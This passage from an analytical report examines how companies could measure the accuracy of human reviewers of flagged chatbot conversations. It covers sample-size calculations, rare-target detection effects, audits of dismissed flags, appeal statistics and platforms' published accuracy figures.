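Suppose reviewers catch 80 per cent of real cases from the excerpt and 90 per cent from the full conversation. By convention, a test should have at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of finding one this large when it exists. For two separate groups, the number of real cases in each is roughly:

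**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196**

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Smaller differences need far more cases.

| Real cases caught under the two views | Real cases per view | Random flags per view, if one in 100 is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | About 30 | 3,000 |
| 80% and 90% | About 200 | 20,000 |
| 86% and 90% | About 1,030 | 103,000 |

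The last row shows the gap between staged access and full reading in the invented queue. A test with 200 real cases per view would detect a gap of that size less than one time in four, so finding "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that staged access misses no more than full reading does.

Few companies could have reviewers read 20,000 random flags under each view. The rotation needs far fewer because it compares views on the same cases. If reviewers catch 12 per cent of real cases only from the full conversation and 2 per cent only from the excerpt, about 110 real cases are enough to compare those two views, whereas two separate groups would need 200 each. The test set also has 600 harmless cases, because telling a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent would take about 585 in each of two separate groups.

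### People miss what they rarely see

A quarter of the cases in this test set are real, compared with one in a hundred in the queue. Reviewers will notice the difference and may look harder than they do when working through the queue.

Radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when few of the cases they read show cancer. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when targets were in 1 per cent of bags as when they were in half.

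However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. These studies all concern images, and there appears to be no similar experiment on people reading chats. Still, a company should assume that its reviewers will catch fewer real cases at work than in the test. The comparison between views is more reliable because reviewers have the same expectations under each, although those expectations may matter more when an excerpt is vague.

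An enriched test set also overstates the share of reviewers' actions that are justified. At the error rates assumed for full reading in the invented queue, reviewers would act on 180 real cases and 12 harmless ones in the test, so 94 per cent of their actions would be right, compared with only 31 per cent in the queue.

To measure how reviewers perform at work, the company can add old cases to the live queue, as Evans and colleagues did. Adding 20 old real cases to 10,000 flags would raise the share of real cases only from 1 to 1.2 per cent, but at that rate it would take 100,000 flags to test 200 cases. The system must stop any referral of an old case before it reaches the police, and reviewers should know that the company sometimes adds old cases.

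Planted cases may do little to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better than having a second person screen the images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms.

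### Reread some of the dismissed flags

Missed cases are among the flags that reviewers dismissed. In the invented queue, staged access leaves about 9,770 dismissed flags, of which about 14 are real. An auditor who rereads 200 of them at random has about a three-in-four chance of finding no missed cases. Finding none would rule out only a miss rate above about 1.5 per cent, which would still allow 147 missed cases, more than the number of real cases in the whole queue.

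Small samples leave wide margins of error even when missed cases are common. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a researcher reread 29 conversations for mistreatment that automatic detectors had missed, and found it in four. That is 13.8 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 30.6 per cent.

Rereading the doubtful dismissals more often is more efficient. The auditor might reread half of the 300 dismissals with the highest danger scores and 1 per cent of the rest, about 245 in all. When estimating the total number of missed cases, each one found in the first group counts as two and each one in the second as 100. The second group is necessary because the software may give low scores to the kind of case that reviewers miss. The auditor should read these dismissed flags mixed with some that reviewers acted on, without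 knowing which are which.

### Check whether extra text changes the verdict

Access logs record how often reviewers ask to see more and whether they then change their minds, but not whether seeing more would have changed a decision when the reviewer didn't ask. The system can test this on a small random sample of flags, say 2 per cent, by showing the reviewer the next stage after they have recorded a decision.

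| Reviewers ask for more | Extra text changes the verdict | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| In 60% of flags | In a third of those requests | Show the most useful turns at the start |
| In 60% of flags | In fewer than 1% of those requests | Show less, and question the reasons for requests |
| In 5% of flags | In 10% of the random sample | Lengthen the excerpt, because reviewers don't recognise the doubtful cases |
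| In 5% of flags | Almost never, in requests or in the sample | Remove a turn from the excerpt and test again |

Extra reading can matter even if it rarely changes a verdict. If 1,000 requests to read more change only five verdicts, but each change catches a real threat and prevents 100 units of loss, the extra reading prevents an average of 0.5 units of loss per request. Not every change is an improvement, so experts should read a sample of the changed cases.

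The company should also sort its known mistakes by where the reviewer could have found the deciding fact. If the reviewer saw the fact and misread it, better training may help. If the fact was in a turn the reviewer didn't see, the excerpt was too short, and only these mistakes support showing more. If the fact was in neither the chat nor the account, as with the nurse's request for photographs of the San Francisco father's son, a longer excerpt would have exposed more private material without preventing the mistake.

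### What appeals can prove

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, argue in a theoretical paper, *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, that a platform has made at least as many wrongful decisions as it has had successful appeals. In their example, a platform promises an error rate of at most 3 per cent, removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. At least 4.7 per cent of the removals were apparently wrong, so the platform has broken its promise unless it can show that more than 36 per cent of the reversals were themselves mistakes.

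This works even if the people who appeal are unusual, because those who don't appeal can only add to the total. But the reversals must come from the same removals the platform counted, and the second reviewer must have judged the same evidence by the same standard. A low count of reversals proves nothing, since a company can lower it by rejecting more appeals.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the relevant numbers for bans, and Anthropic's figures for the previous half-year allow a comparison.

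| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5 per cent, while the success rate of appeals tripled. Either more of the bans were wrong or Anthropic became more willing to reverse them. If all 42,000 reversals were of bans made in the same six months, at least 0.37 per cent of those bans were wrong. If users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the figure would be 10.6 per cent. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bans a person reviewed, so the table can't show whether its reviewers see enough.

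In the EU, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside dispute bodies overturned 52 per cent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People take their strongest grievances to these bodies, so the share of all moderation decisions that are wrong is certainly lower than half. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up, which can uncover missed cases (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The centre covers six social media platforms and no chatbots.

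### Auditing exposes people too

In the 800-case test, at least four strangers read each conversation in full and three more see part of it or a redacted or summarised version. People who object to even one reviewer reading their chat will almost certainly object to this test.

Invented chats avoid the problem, and the people who write them know the right answer. Outsiders can use them too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers used a fictional 13-year-old's account to report 20 harmful ChatGPT replies. OpenAI answered only one of the reports within two weeks. But writers tend to put clues where they expect a reviewer to look, so tests with invented chats may overstate how well a short excerpt works.

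A company could test with real chats by asking users who have won an appeal or recovered from a crisis for permission to use theirs. People planning violence won't volunteer, so this works better for self-harm and false alarms than for threats.

Testing on old cases that reviewers have already read in full exposes no new users' conversations, but it does let more people read the old ones. It also leaves out anything the earlier reviewers never opened. Small samples limit the exposure but can detect only large differences. It therefore makes sense to start with invented chats, discard any view that clearly fails, and use real conversations only to choose among the rest.

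An audit can also reduce exposure overall. In the invented queue, switching from full reading to staged access means reviewers read 8,505 fewer full conversations for every 10,000 flags. The test would prevent more reading than it causes within a single queue of that size, but only if the company makes the switch because of the results. This won't satisfy someone who sees privacy as a right, because the 800 people in the test are not the ones who benefit.

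### What companies publish about accuracy

EU law requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of removed content that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught.

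| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its software was right almost 99 per cent of the time but missed nearly everything it was meant to find. That is possible when most content is harmless. For this reason, Wei, Zufall and Jia's *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* considers plain accuracy unsuitable for such problems. It adds that the law doesn't specify what to measure accuracy against. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could count every decision that survives appeal as accurate, which would let it improve its score by granting fewer appeals. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy rate of 99.2 per cent for the first half of 2025, well above the 91.8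 per cent in the table for the next six months, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

These figures describe software. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a reporting template that puts accuracy under automated moderation and human moderators under a separate heading, "human resources". In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook told it to publish precision and recall for human decisions as well. It still hadn't done so more than six years later, according to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

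AI companies disclose less about their reviewers than about their enforcement totals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, says that human oversight helps prevent mistakes but gives no error rate; the data is in separate templates. OpenAI's page on content moderation explains how to appeal but not how many users appeal or how many succeed. Anthropic's ban and appeal figures are more informative, but they include no estimate of missed cases.

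OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will discuss how well the company's safeguards work and include anonymised examples, with "relevant data" to support the findings. OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any measure of its reviewers' accuracy. Examples can show how a reviewer reasoned, but OpenAI will choose them, and they can't include missed cases it never found. Readers would learn more if OpenAI published how many dismissed flags someone reread, how many of those dismissals were wrong, and how much of each conversation the first reviewer saw.
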